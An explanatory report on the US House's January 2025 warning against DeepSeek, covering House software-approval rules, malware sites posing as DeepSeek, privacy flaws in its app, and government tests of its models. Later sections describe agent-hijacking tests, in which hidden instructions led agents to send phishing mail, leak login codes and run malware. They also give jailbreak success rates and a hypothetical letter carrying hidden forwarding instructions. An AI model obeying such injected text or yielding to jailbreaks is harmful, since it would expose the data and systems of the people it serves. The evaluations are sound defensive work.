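# The US House of Representatives' January 2025 warning against using DeepSeek

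## DeepSeek and the House's rules for AI software before the warning

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that runs a chatbot of the same name. On January 30, 2025, ten days after the company released a model called R1, Axios reported that the US House of Representatives had warned its offices against using DeepSeek. The warning came from the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), whose office runs the House's technology, cybersecurity and other support services. The CAO told offices in a notice that DeepSeek was under review and "currently unauthorized for official House use", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US congressional offices warned not to use DeepSeek, Axios reports*. The CAO had applied the same status to American chatbots since 2023, under an approval procedure that the House already used for other software.

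### The company, the app and the model

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. On January 15, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced a free phone app in Apple's and Google's stores. The app ran at first on an older model, V3. Users sign in with an email address or a Google or Apple account, can upload files, and see the same chat history on every device. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20 and offered it on its website the same day.

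R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it was trained. DeepSeek's researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. They rewarded correct answers and a fixed output format, and supplied no human-written solutions to imitate. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added further rounds of training to produce R1. DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1 as equal to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

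By January 27 the app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. That day Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about a sixth of its market value as investors wondered whether AI needed as many expensive chips as they had assumed. According to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), President Trump called the news a "wake-up call" for American companies. Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as the company claimed and said there were security concerns. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, saw "good news" in it because American companies could build on the technology if it proved valid.

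Cornyn's remark makes sense only if he meant the model and not the app, and people have confused the two ever since. The DeepSeek app is a service that sends whatever a user types or uploads to the company's servers, where the model generates a reply and the company stores the conversation. Programmers who pay to connect their own software to DeepSeek also send their text to the company.

DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model. It published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The license lets anyone copy, alter and sell them. The company added six smaller models trained to imitate R1's output. The full R1 needs a server with several high-end chips, but the smallest of the six can run on a laptop. People who run any of these models on their own computers do not have to send DeepSeek anything,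 though questions remain about how the models behave, such as what they refuse to discuss or how easily an attacker can manipulate them.

A third-party product is software from another company that contains a DeepSeek model or was built with one. The user's text goes to the company that sells the product or to the cloud provider it rents from, and reaches DeepSeek only if the seller uses DeepSeek's own servers. The user may not know that a DeepSeek model is involved. To enforce a ban, an IT department can block an app by name on the phones it manages, but that block will not catch a model inside a product with a different name.

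### Who approves software in the House

Under House rules, members elect the CAO at the start of each Congress, and either the House or the Speaker can remove the CAO. The rules also make the Committee on House Administration, a committee of members, responsible for policy direction and oversight of the office. According to *House Practice*, the House's manual, the CAO reports to the committee twice a year. A decision by the CAO to bar a piece of software is therefore administrative, needs no floor vote and binds only the House. The Senate makes its own choices. In the spring of 2024, when the House had approved one chatbot, the Senate allowed three, with conditions, according to FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House*.

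Clocker (2024), the deputy CAO at the time, gave the fullest public account of the procedure in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Clocker told the committee that House policy requires two reviews of a commercial chatbot: a legal review by the CAO's Office of Administrative Counsel and a security review by the CAO's Office of Cybersecurity. The CAO then makes a recommendation and the committee decides.

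The House already had a similar process for cloud services, which run on a vendor's computers instead of the House's own, and had approved about 160 of them. In the Subcommittee on Modernization's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), members told staff that they could request additional AI tools and that the CAO would handle those requests in much the same way. Clocker also wanted to re-examine approved services whenever their vendors added AI features. This is the part of his testimony most relevant to third-party products, because such a review is how the House might find a DeepSeek model in software it had cleared years earlier.

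Clocker warned offices that staff who use unvetted tools put their own data at risk and may compromise the House network, and that a website is not safe or authorized just because it opens in a browser. No one is required to use an approved tool, and each member of the House decides how much their own office will use it.

In 2024 the House turned this practice into a formal AI policy. That spring, the Committee on House Administration had published guardrails, including requirements that humans make significant decisions and that policies address privacy and data security. The policy took effect on August 28, according to *House Unveils Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Edwards, 2024), and the committee and the CAO announced it on September 19. It lists permitted and prohibited uses. The CAO assesses AI tools for defined use cases, and the committee approves them only for those uses. A chatbot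 approved for summarizing public reports may therefore still be off limits for letters from constituents.

In an October 2024 report, the Committee on House Administration (2024) described how the House vets requests to use AI. The cybersecurity staff investigate each request, senior staff in the CAO's AI Center of Excellence discuss the findings, and the CAO sends the committee a recommendation. House staff also received a form for proposing new uses and a list of the uses already vetted, with the status of each.

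The policy's full text is secret because its cybersecurity recommendations are too sensitive to release, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). The CAO's inventory of AI uses is also internal. Outsiders can therefore learn which steps a product like DeepSeek had to go through but not what standard it had to meet, and they cannot check whether the reviewers held a Chinese product to the same standard as an American one. The CAO's earlier decisions are the best evidence on that point.

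### TikTok, ChatGPT Plus and Copilot

The first of these decisions concerned TikTok, a video app owned by the Beijing-based company ByteDance. In August 2022, the CAO's cybersecurity office sent House offices an advisory that rated the app high-risk. The cybersecurity office objected to TikTok's lack of transparency about how it protects customer data, the excessive permissions it demands on a phone, and its security risks. It also reminded staff that the app was Chinese-owned. At this stage, the office only recommended against using TikTok. TikTok disputed the facts in the advisory and asked the House to withdraw it, according to The Record's *TikTok asks House of Representatives to rescind cyber advisory about company*.

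Four months later, the recommendation became a ban. In a December 27, 2022 notice quoted in Blaze Media's *TikTok now prohibited on House mobile devices*, Catherine Szpindor, then the CAO, told staff that the committee had authorized her cybersecurity office to remove TikTok from all House-managed devices. Staff could no longer download the app to a House phone, and the CAO's office would contact anyone who already had it. The stated reason was less detailed than in August, and Matishak's *TikTok banned from House of Representatives devices* quoted only a "high risk to users due to a number of security risks".

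The timing was largely due to a spending bill that Congress had passed the week before, which barred TikTok from executive branch devices. That ban did not cover Congress, so the CAO worked with the committee on a similar rule for the House, as a spokesperson explained in SoS-VO's *US House of Representatives Bans TikTok on Its Devices*. Neither measure covered personal devices, so government workers could still use TikTok on them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok app banned from all U.S. House of Representatives-managed devices* (2022) noted. TikTok dismissed the government-wide ban as a political gesture that would do nothing for national security.

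OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the CAO's lawyers and cybersecurity staff reviewed it along with Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot). Only ChatGPT passed. Clocker testified that the committee could approve the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, because the House had secured changes to its legal terms and conditions.

Szpindor announced the approval in a notice dated June 23, 2023, which reached staff the following Monday, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). In *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*, Szpindor (2023) allowed offices to experiment with the tool but not to make it part of their regular work. They could enter only non-sensitive data and could not paste in blocks of nonpublic text. They also had to turn on privacy settings, off by default, that stop OpenAI from keeping the chat history and feeding conversations into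 its model. The free version remained prohibited because it lacked privacy features that she considered necessary to protect House data.

These limits came from a trial that began in April 2023. More than 200 staffers from about 150 offices tried ChatGPT Plus and reported on what worked. They used it to draft memos and press releases, summarize reports and answer constituents' letters, and many praised the time it saved. They also found it unreliable on legislative text and court cases.

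Near the end of her notice, Szpindor wrote that no other version of ChatGPT, and no other large language model, was authorized for use in the House. She then referred staff to an internal page that sorted cloud services into authorized, in review and not authorized. Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company the following month, so the House's general bar on unapproved chatbots, the part of the notice most relevant to DeepSeek, is slightly older than the company.

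Microsoft's Copilot fell under that bar from the start. Clocker confirmed in January 2024 that no commercial chatbot except ChatGPT Plus met House requirements. On March 29, 2024, the CAO went further and had Copilot removed from all House Windows computers and blocked on them, as Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) confirmed. Copilot's formal status hardly changed, but enforcement did, because Microsoft had begun to ship Copilot as part of Windows and it could appear on a House computer without anyone having asked for it.

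Szpindor cited a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to guidance quoted in Axios' *Scoop* on the Copilot ban. Her reason did not involve foreign governments. Her office said the ban covered the commercial version and that it would evaluate a government version once Microsoft had one. Microsoft replied that it recognized government users' higher security needs and planned to deliver suitable tools later that year. The House eventually approved Copilot.

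The Copilot reasoning applies almost exactly to the DeepSeek app, which sends whatever a staffer types to a cloud service that the House has not approved. The CAO could have kept the app off House devices for that reason alone, even if its maker had been in California. The reasoning applies poorly to the open-weight model, because a copy of R1 on the House's own computers would not leak data to an outside cloud. By the autumn of 2024 the CAO was testing Amazon's Bedrock, which lets customers choose among models inside their own secure environment, though the committee's report did not mention DeepSeek in connection with the test.

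Chinese ownership also mattered. The CAO explicitly objected to TikTok's ownership. The American companies had further chances at approval. OpenAI got approval after its terms changed, and Microsoft was promised another review. TikTok asked the House to reconsider, but the app was off House phones by the end of the year. DeepSeek resembled Copilot in what it did with House data and TikTok in its ownership, and the House's public rules did not specify which would matter more.

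## The notice of January 2025 and what the House did next

The wording of the DeepSeek notice is known only from reports by Axios and The Epoch Times, which each obtained it. In the passages they quoted, the CAO warned about malware but did not mention Chinese ownership or the risk of House data leaking to an outside cloud.

### What the CAO told House offices

The CAO sent the notice to congressional offices in a mass email no later than Thursday, January 30, 2025, when Axios published its story. The CAO labeled DeepSeek both "under review" and "unauthorized". These are separate categories on the House's internal list of cloud services, but offices may not use products in either one.

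The CAO also announced technical measures. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Axios* (2025), its version of the Axios story, wrote that the House had acted "to restrict DeepSeek's functionality on all House-issued devices" and that staff could not install DeepSeek on official phones, computers or tablets. Richman (2025) reported in *House Offices Warned to Not Use DeepSeek*, for The Epoch Times, that a House device with DeepSeek on it would face "restrictions of access to House IT resources" until someone uninstalled the app. The CAO promised to keep monitoring DeepSeek for security concerns and reminded staff to be vigilant with any AI tool.

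As written, the DeepSeek notice was stricter than those the CAO issued for some other apps. When the CAO banned TikTok in 2022 and WhatsApp in June 2025, it told staff who had the app on a House device only to expect a message about it.

Neither outlet explained what restricting DeepSeek's "functionality" meant. The CAO may have blocked the website on House devices, stopped the app from opening, or both. The difference matters because staff could still use DeepSeek in a browser if only the app were blocked. The CAO was clearer when it banned WhatsApp, ruling out "any mobile, desktop, or web browser versions" in the email that Axios obtained.

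### Who and what the notice covered

Axios ran its story under the headline "Congress bans staff use of DeepSeek", which is too broad, and other outlets exaggerated further. Mezha's *US Congress bans employees from using DeepSeek* (2025), on a Ukrainian news site, said that Congress had "passed a law" against the use of DeepSeek by federal employees. The notice was not a law, and it did not apply to the executive branch, where nearly all federal employees work. In February 2025 FedScoop's editor in chief, Matt Bracken, cited Axios when he wrote that DeepSeek was also banned on Senate devices. He was probably mistaken, because the Axios text that Report republished names only the House, and a different officer, the Senate Sergeant at Arms, oversees technology in the Senate.

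The notice covered official House work and House equipment. The Chief Administrative Officer presented it as provisional by using the words "at this time" and "currently".

The notice forbids staffers from using DeepSeek for House work even on their own phones, but the technical measures reach only House devices. The CAO would therefore be unlikely to find out if a staffer pasted a draft speech into DeepSeek on a personal phone. Asking DeepSeek for a recipe on the same phone at home would break no rule. Staffers' own devices were still a concern in March 2026, when Wong (2026), writing on behalf of three organizations with an interest in congressional security, asked House appropriators to have the CAO offer staff voluntary help in securing their personal devices and accounts.

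In the quoted passages, the CAO also referred only to "DeepSeek", without distinguishing the company's app from its models. It is therefore unclear whether the notice applied to a copy of R1 hosted by an American cloud provider, or to a DeepSeek model inside a product that the House already allowed. The answer made little difference to staff who wanted to use R1 through an American provider, because the 2023 rule on unapproved chatbots already restricted such use.

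### Malware under DeepSeek's name

The one specific danger both outlets quoted was that "threat actors are already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software and infect devices". "Threat actor" is security jargon for anyone who carries out attacks, from a lone criminal to a hostile state.

The sentence could mean that attackers were putting DeepSeek's name on their own malware, infecting people through DeepSeek's real app, or getting the model to write malicious code for them. NDTV's *US Congress Bans Employees From Installing DeepSeek On Phones, Computers* (2025) paraphrased the warning as saying that attackers had exploited the chatbot itself. Security firms that investigated attacks on would-be DeepSeek users that winter found instead that criminals were using DeepSeek's name.

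The first reports came just before the Axios story. On January 29, Kaspersky's *Deep waters of AI* (2025) described fake DeepSeek registration pages that could collect email addresses and passwords. Heavy demand and a reported cyberattack on DeepSeek were causing many real sign-ups to fail at the time, so frustrated users had a reason to try another page.

On the same day, someone uploaded two malicious packages, deepseeek and deepseekai, to the Python Package Index, a public library of ready-made code for programmers. The packages stole environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and access keys. According to Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*, the index's administrators quarantined both packages within half an hour of the first upload and deleted them about 20 minutes later. By then the packages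 had 222 downloads, just over half from the United States. There were fewer victims than downloads, because some downloads came from automated copying tools and the malicious code ran only if a user typed a particular command. Positive Technologies called the attack relatively harmless.

On January 30 Cyble's *DeepSeek's Growing Influence Sparks a Surge in Frauds and Phishing Attacks* (2025) listed seven suspicious sites, most of them designed to take visitors' money. Two displayed a QR code that gave criminals access to the cryptocurrency wallets of visitors who scanned it. Another offered shares in DeepSeek, a private company, at a web address its owner had registered the day before. Cyble also found files that more closely matched the CAO's description. Their names began with "DeepSeek", and they contained AMOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Mac computers.

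Around the same time, ESET's *How scammers are exploiting DeepSeek's rise* described a convincing copy of DeepSeek's website. The copy replaced the real site's "Start now" button with a "Download Now" button that delivered a malicious installer. The installer was digitally signed in the name of a transport company, which could make it look more trustworthy.

The number of fake DeepSeek sites grew quickly. By early February, the researcher Dominic Alvieri had seen well over 50 active sites and more than a thousand web addresses that someone was probably preparing for misuse, according to SecurityWeek's *Fake DeepSeek Sites Used for Credential Phishing, Crypto Theft, Scams*. Another SecurityWeek article reported a total of around 2,600 sites between December 1, 2024 and February 3, 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because a lookalike address may never host anything harmful.

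Kaspersky's researchers published a more detailed account in Securelist's *Trojans disguised as AI*, which Apostol (2025), in *More DeepSeek Mirror Websites Appear as Cybercriminals Exploit Its Popularity*, covered on March 7. They found three groups of fake sites:

- Sites in one group offered a DeepSeek program for Windows that copied browser cookies, login details and cryptocurrency wallet information.
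- Another group's installer gave the attackers remote access to the victim's computer. A post on X that linked to one of these sites had 1.2 million views, though bots had probably made most of its reposts.
- A third group, aimed mainly at Chinese speakers, included malware that imitated Ollama, a program for running models such as R1 on one's own computer. Even people who wanted to keep their text away from DeepSeek's servers could fall for it.

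The researchers judged that the campaigns were widespread and not aimed at specific users, and none of these firms reported an infection in the House.

The CAO's warning was therefore timely and, if it referred to impostors, accurate. But a criminal can name a file "DeepSeek" without accessing the company's software or exploiting a weakness in it. *Surge in Phishing Scams Exploiting DeepSeek AI Tool* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to misuse of the brand and not to a malfunction of the AI system. Researchers did find flaws in DeepSeek's own app, but those call for different remedies.

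Removing the genuine app from a House phone doesn't protect staff from a fake login page. A ban helps against impostors mainly by giving staff less reason to search for DeepSeek downloads. The ban made more sense on Windows computers. DeepSeek had no official Windows program, so any file presented as one was at best unofficial and quite possibly malware. Disconnecting a computer that had such a file was a reasonable precaution.

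The same argument would apply to any popular chatbot. Kaspersky had earlier found malware disguised as ChatGPT programs, and one of the fake DeepSeek sites later switched to offering a fake version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The House had still approved a version of ChatGPT, so malware disguised as DeepSeek cannot explain on its own why DeepSeek stayed unauthorized.

### The House and Senate approve other chatbots

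In its June 2025 story on WhatsApp, Axios still listed DeepSeek among the products under "at least partial bans", along with Copilot and apps from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. According to Richman, the CAO began blocking ByteDance's apps in August 2024.

Copilot left that group three months later, when House Speaker Mike Johnson announced on September 17, 2025, that the House would adopt it in a one-year pilot with up to 6,000 licenses. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* described both a chatbot for members and staff and a version connected to email and files for a limited number of people in each office. Technical staff had been testing them since June. The CAO had blocked Copilot in 2024 over leaks to unapproved cloud services, and the House now promised "heightened legal and data protections". Microsoft gained entry much as OpenAI had in 2023, with a version whose terms the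 House could accept.

Johnson's office said the House was also evaluating the business versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as USAi, a federal platform for AI tools. In a message to staff that day, the CAO mentioned reviews of Apple Intelligence and Adobe's cloud software, according to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall*. DeepSeek does not appear in the reported lists. Approving it would have been politically awkward, because Johnson had warned in January that China was trying to "get a leg up on us in AI" and now presented the Copilot deal as evidence that the House was serious about winning the AI race.

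Ward (2025) wrote in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, written testimony from the CAO's office that December, that the CAO's review of cloud products covers technical specifications and suitability for House work as well as security and legal terms. More than 90 applications were approved for use in members' offices. Ward defended the strict review by citing vendors with repeated security failures and a member who permanently lost all of their constituent records because of a vendor's technical limitations.

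House offices could sign up for Copilot from January 2026. By April, the CAO had "conditionally approved" Copilot, Google's Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Anthropic's Claude Pro, among other tools, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). Roll Call relied on a review of internal policies by the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staffers. In March, the foundation's Aubrey Wilson (2026) had complained to House appropriators that the cybersecurity reviews took too long for such a fast-changing technology. She also said the CAO's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding.

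In the Senate, the chief information officer under the Sergeant at Arms approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise in March 2026. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduced the memo in full. Every Senate employee could use Copilot Chat and would get a license for one of the other two, all for free. Since 2023 the Senate had allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. An October 2025 policy set up one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data. These three tools were the first approved for official data, as Wilson explained in FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In April 2026 the Sergeant at Arms told a subcommittee that her staff were assessing about 40 AI tools.

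Approval lists only partly show which chatbots staff use. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), published in August, found that most of the staffers interviewed did not know the rules. House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' information into chatbots or to use AI to make deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Violations can in theory lead to dismissal or prison, but nobody interviewed knew of anyone the House or Senate had formally disciplined. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, though Grok was not among the chatbots that the article listed as cleared. One aide had put years of text messages into a personal Claude account. Only about half of the 6,000 Copilot licenses were in use, although the House had extended the deal. If staff use DeepSeek less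 than other unapproved chatbots, the blocks on House devices are probably a bigger reason than the written rule.

No outcome of the DeepSeek review has become public. Ward did not mention DeepSeek, and neither do the published accounts of approved tools in 2026. Wilson told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, so these omissions are weak evidence of what the reviewers concluded. The CAO may have rejected DeepSeek, let the review lapse or left it open. In each case DeepSeek would remain off limits for House work.

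## What researchers found in DeepSeek's app and models

When Axios reported on the CAO's notice, DeepSeek was already publicly known to store users' data in China and to have left a database of chats open to the internet. Most of the other evidence of problems with its products came later.

### Storage in China and an open database

DeepSeek acknowledged in its privacy policy that it stores data on servers in China, Tau reported for the Associated Press in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (2025). Chinese law gives the state broad power to demand such data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies seek data for national security or criminal investigations. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies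 to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security wrote in a 2026 order on DeepSeek that Chinese agencies have "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure.

Chinese officials could therefore obtain a House aide's chats. It is much harder to find out whether they have obtained anyone's, because outside researchers can see data leave a phone or browser but not what happens to it on a server in China.

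The cloud security company Wiz reported the first technical finding on January 29, 2025, the day before the Axios story. Its researchers identified about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing addresses, checked them for connections other than those that ordinary web pages use, and found two that led to a database that required no password. They could list its contents by typing commands into a browser. One table held more than a million log entries, dating back to January 6, with chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have copied passwords and files from the server.

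DeepSeek fixed the exposure promptly after Wiz reported it. The researchers had deliberately only listed what was there, so they did not establish how many users the logs covered or whether anyone else had found them. The exposure is evidence of carelessness, which can happen at a company in any country, not spying. It was still a better reason to keep House data away from DeepSeek than the malware in the CAO's notice, because it involved the company's own service and real users' chats.

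### The China Mobile code

A week later, Feroot Security, a Canadian web security company, reported a possible link to the Chinese state. Feroot had deciphered a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's web login page. The script appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device, and it contained links to identity-checking systems that belong to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. The US Federal Communications Commission refused China Mobile permission to operate in the United States in 2019, and the Pentagon has linked the company to the Chinese military.

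The Associated Press took the findings to two academic security experts, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary. Both confirmed that the code was there. But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, according to Tau. They could not rule out transfers for other users, and Reardon thought the code was probably active for some people or some ways of logging in. The code may have been there to check the phone numbers of China Mobile's customers, but the researchers did not establish its purpose. They examined only the web version. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not respond to requests for comment.

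Representative Darin LaHood, who was proposing to ban DeepSeek from government devices, soon repeated the claim without these qualifications. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that DeepSeek stored Americans' data "for unidentified use by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek itself said it stored Americans' data in China. Feroot had added only that a second recipient might get login information, not chats.

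### The iPhone app

On February 6, NowSecure (2025), a company that screens mobile apps for clients, published the most detailed examination of the DeepSeek app. Its researchers ran the app on real Apple devices, recorded the data it sent and reverse-engineered parts of its code.

Apple's operating system has a protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data without encryption. DeepSeek's developers had switched it off for the whole app, which sent some registration and device data unencrypted, including the language setting and the operating system. Anyone who controlled a network along the way could read or change this data. NowSecure also warned that prompts, the text users type, could be exposed. However, the unencrypted traffic it documented was about the device, and the chat address in its list of addresses the app contacted uses encryption.

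The app encrypted other data in a way that was easy to undo. It used an outdated method called Triple DES, with a key written into the app where anyone who takes the software apart can find it. In the case the researchers traced, the encrypted item was a user ID. They also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a file on the device, although an attacker would generally need the unlocked phone in hand.

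NowSecure used a hypothetical example to explain why device data matters. Two people ask DeepSeek the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student writing a paper. The other is using the latest iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and would interest a spy much more. A congressional aide could stand out in the same way, especially since the app recorded the device's name, which on Apple devices often includes the owner's name.

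Some of the data went to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States on an American telecom company's network, so a server's location does not show who ends up with the data. NowSecure could not tell whether ByteDance was only renting cloud services to DeepSeek or received the data for other purposes, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). KrebsOnSecurity asked DeepSeek for comment and published no reply.

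Outsiders could check these findings more easily than most claims about DeepSeek. A week later, the IT department at Canada's University of Waterloo wrote in *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) that it had confirmed the missing encryption itself. NowSecure, which sells this kind of testing, had not finished analyzing the Android version and acknowledged that many other apps collect similar data.

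DeepSeek could have fixed the encryption flaws in an update, and NowSecure advised clients to test every new version of an app. Homeland Security's July 2026 order still cited the February 2025 analysis, as Bot Mutiny noted. An analysis that old is weak evidence about the app government employees would have been using by then.

### The Select Committee and South Korea's regulator

In April 2025 a House committee and a foreign regulator each published findings on where DeepSeek's data went, and the regulator's were better supported. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China and has no role in approving House software, published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16. The committee called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and wrote that the app "siphons data back" to China and that the model covertly censors information. It also accused the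 company of building the model with stolen American technology.

According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee found that Americans' data reached China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. That description fits China Mobile. If the committee meant that company, it presented as fact a transfer that Feroot and the two academics had looked for but not observed.

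The committee's best-known figure, 85%, refers to DeepSeek's censorship of responses on topics that the CCP considers politically sensitive. The Federalist's *Report AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025) quotes the committee's wording, which includes this limit. Taipei Times (2025) left it out, reporting that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses. A question about Taiwan might well get a distorted answer, but the figure doesn't apply to a request to shorten a press release about a new bridge.

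South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced on April 24 that it had found DeepSeek was sending users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek also sent the company device, network and app information, according to Nukta.

DeepSeek did not deny the transfers. It said that the cloud company was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the data to improve security and the user experience, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The regulator replied that neither purpose required sending entire prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10, and the regulator told it to have the prompts it had already sent deleted.

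The Korean regulator's findings are the strongest evidence about DeepSeek's data flows. Feroot had found code that could send login data to another company. The regulator found actual transfers of what people typed, and DeepSeek admitted them. The case does not prove that American users' prompts took the same route, but NowSecure had already seen the app send device data to the same platform. The case also does not show that the Chinese government received anything. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the government had never asked companies to collect and store data in such ways and never would.

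### Tests of the models

The US government's main tests examined DeepSeek's models rather than its app, website or servers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST published the results on September 30, 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

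Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models rather than the company's service. The weaknesses CAISI found are therefore in the models' weights (their trained parameters) and will be present in any unmodified copy.

The most relevant test for an office involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make it do something harmful. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. According to Ticong,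 R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

A second set of tests covered misuse. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to ignore its safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is a serious public safety concern because it makes the model more useful to criminals, but it matters less for the House, whose staff have little reason to jailbreak a chatbot.

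CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American models. The rates were low, at least in English. On one set of questions, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

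Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But the gaps on hijacking and jailbreaks are too wide to be explained by how the department presented the results, and an independent group later found similar weaknesses in a newer model.

That model was V4 Pro. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated only its ability and cost, and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. In May, *Security Stress Test*, a study for the AI safety research group FAR.AI, tested the model's safeguards (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The model refused every harmful request made directly. With any of three fairly simple jailbreaks, it complied at least 98% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. One of the jailbreaks had been circulating on social media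 since an earlier DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a model from another Chinese company with other models, including V4. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model and ran an automated search for new ones. None of the known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably more resistant than the other open-weight models. Being Chinese evidently does not make a model easy to hijack, so DeepSeek's results are weak evidence about other Chinese companies' models.

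None of these evaluations measured whether the code DeepSeek's models write is secure. CAISI's software tests checked whether the code worked, and code can pass such tests while still being vulnerable to attack. The evaluations also don't cover DeepSeek's newest model, which came out in mid-October 2026, days before the federal order became public, according to *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026).

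### One letter, three products

Suppose a veteran writes to her representative about a late disability payment and includes her address, diagnosis and Social Security number. An aide pastes the letter into an AI tool for a summary. House guidance forbids entering such a letter into any chatbot, but if the aide uses DeepSeek, the consequences depend on which kind of DeepSeek product it is.

| Concern | DeepSeek app | DeepSeek model hosted by an American company | Third-party product with a DeepSeek model inside |
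|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the letter | DeepSeek | The hosting company | The seller, its cloud provider and possibly DeepSeek |
| Storage in China, where the state can demand the letter | Yes | No | Only if the seller uses DeepSeek's servers |
| Flaws and tracking in DeepSeek's app or login page | Yes | No | No |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes, unless the host has changed the model | Yes, unless the seller has changed the model |
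| Hidden instructions in the letter | Could distort the summary | Could distort the summary | Could also trigger actions if the product controls email or files |
| Aide unaware that DeepSeek is involved | No | Unlikely | Quite possibly |

If the aide uses the app, the veteran's diagnosis goes to a server in China, along with information about the aide's account and device. Before April 10, 2025, a copy might also have gone to the ByteDance affiliate. The letter never reaches DeepSeek if the aide uses the American host instead. The veteran's privacy depends in that case on the host's security and its contract with the House, as it would with any American chatbot.

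The third case is the hardest to judge from outside. If the aide's office uses a program that sorts mail and drafts replies, the seller may be the only one who knows which model it uses and where that model runs.

Hijacking would also do the most damage with such a program. Anyone can write to a member of Congress, so an attacker could send a letter with hidden instructions to forward other constituents' mail. A program with access to the office's email might forward it, while a chatbot without tools could at worst produce a bad summary. An American model would pose this risk too, though a smaller one if CAISI's results hold in real offices.

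### Whether local hosting removes the risk

American chatbots also collect what people type, which is a common objection to singling out DeepSeek. This collection is why the CAO made staff turn on ChatGPT's privacy settings in 2023. Tau noted that fingerprinting is also common among technology companies everywhere.

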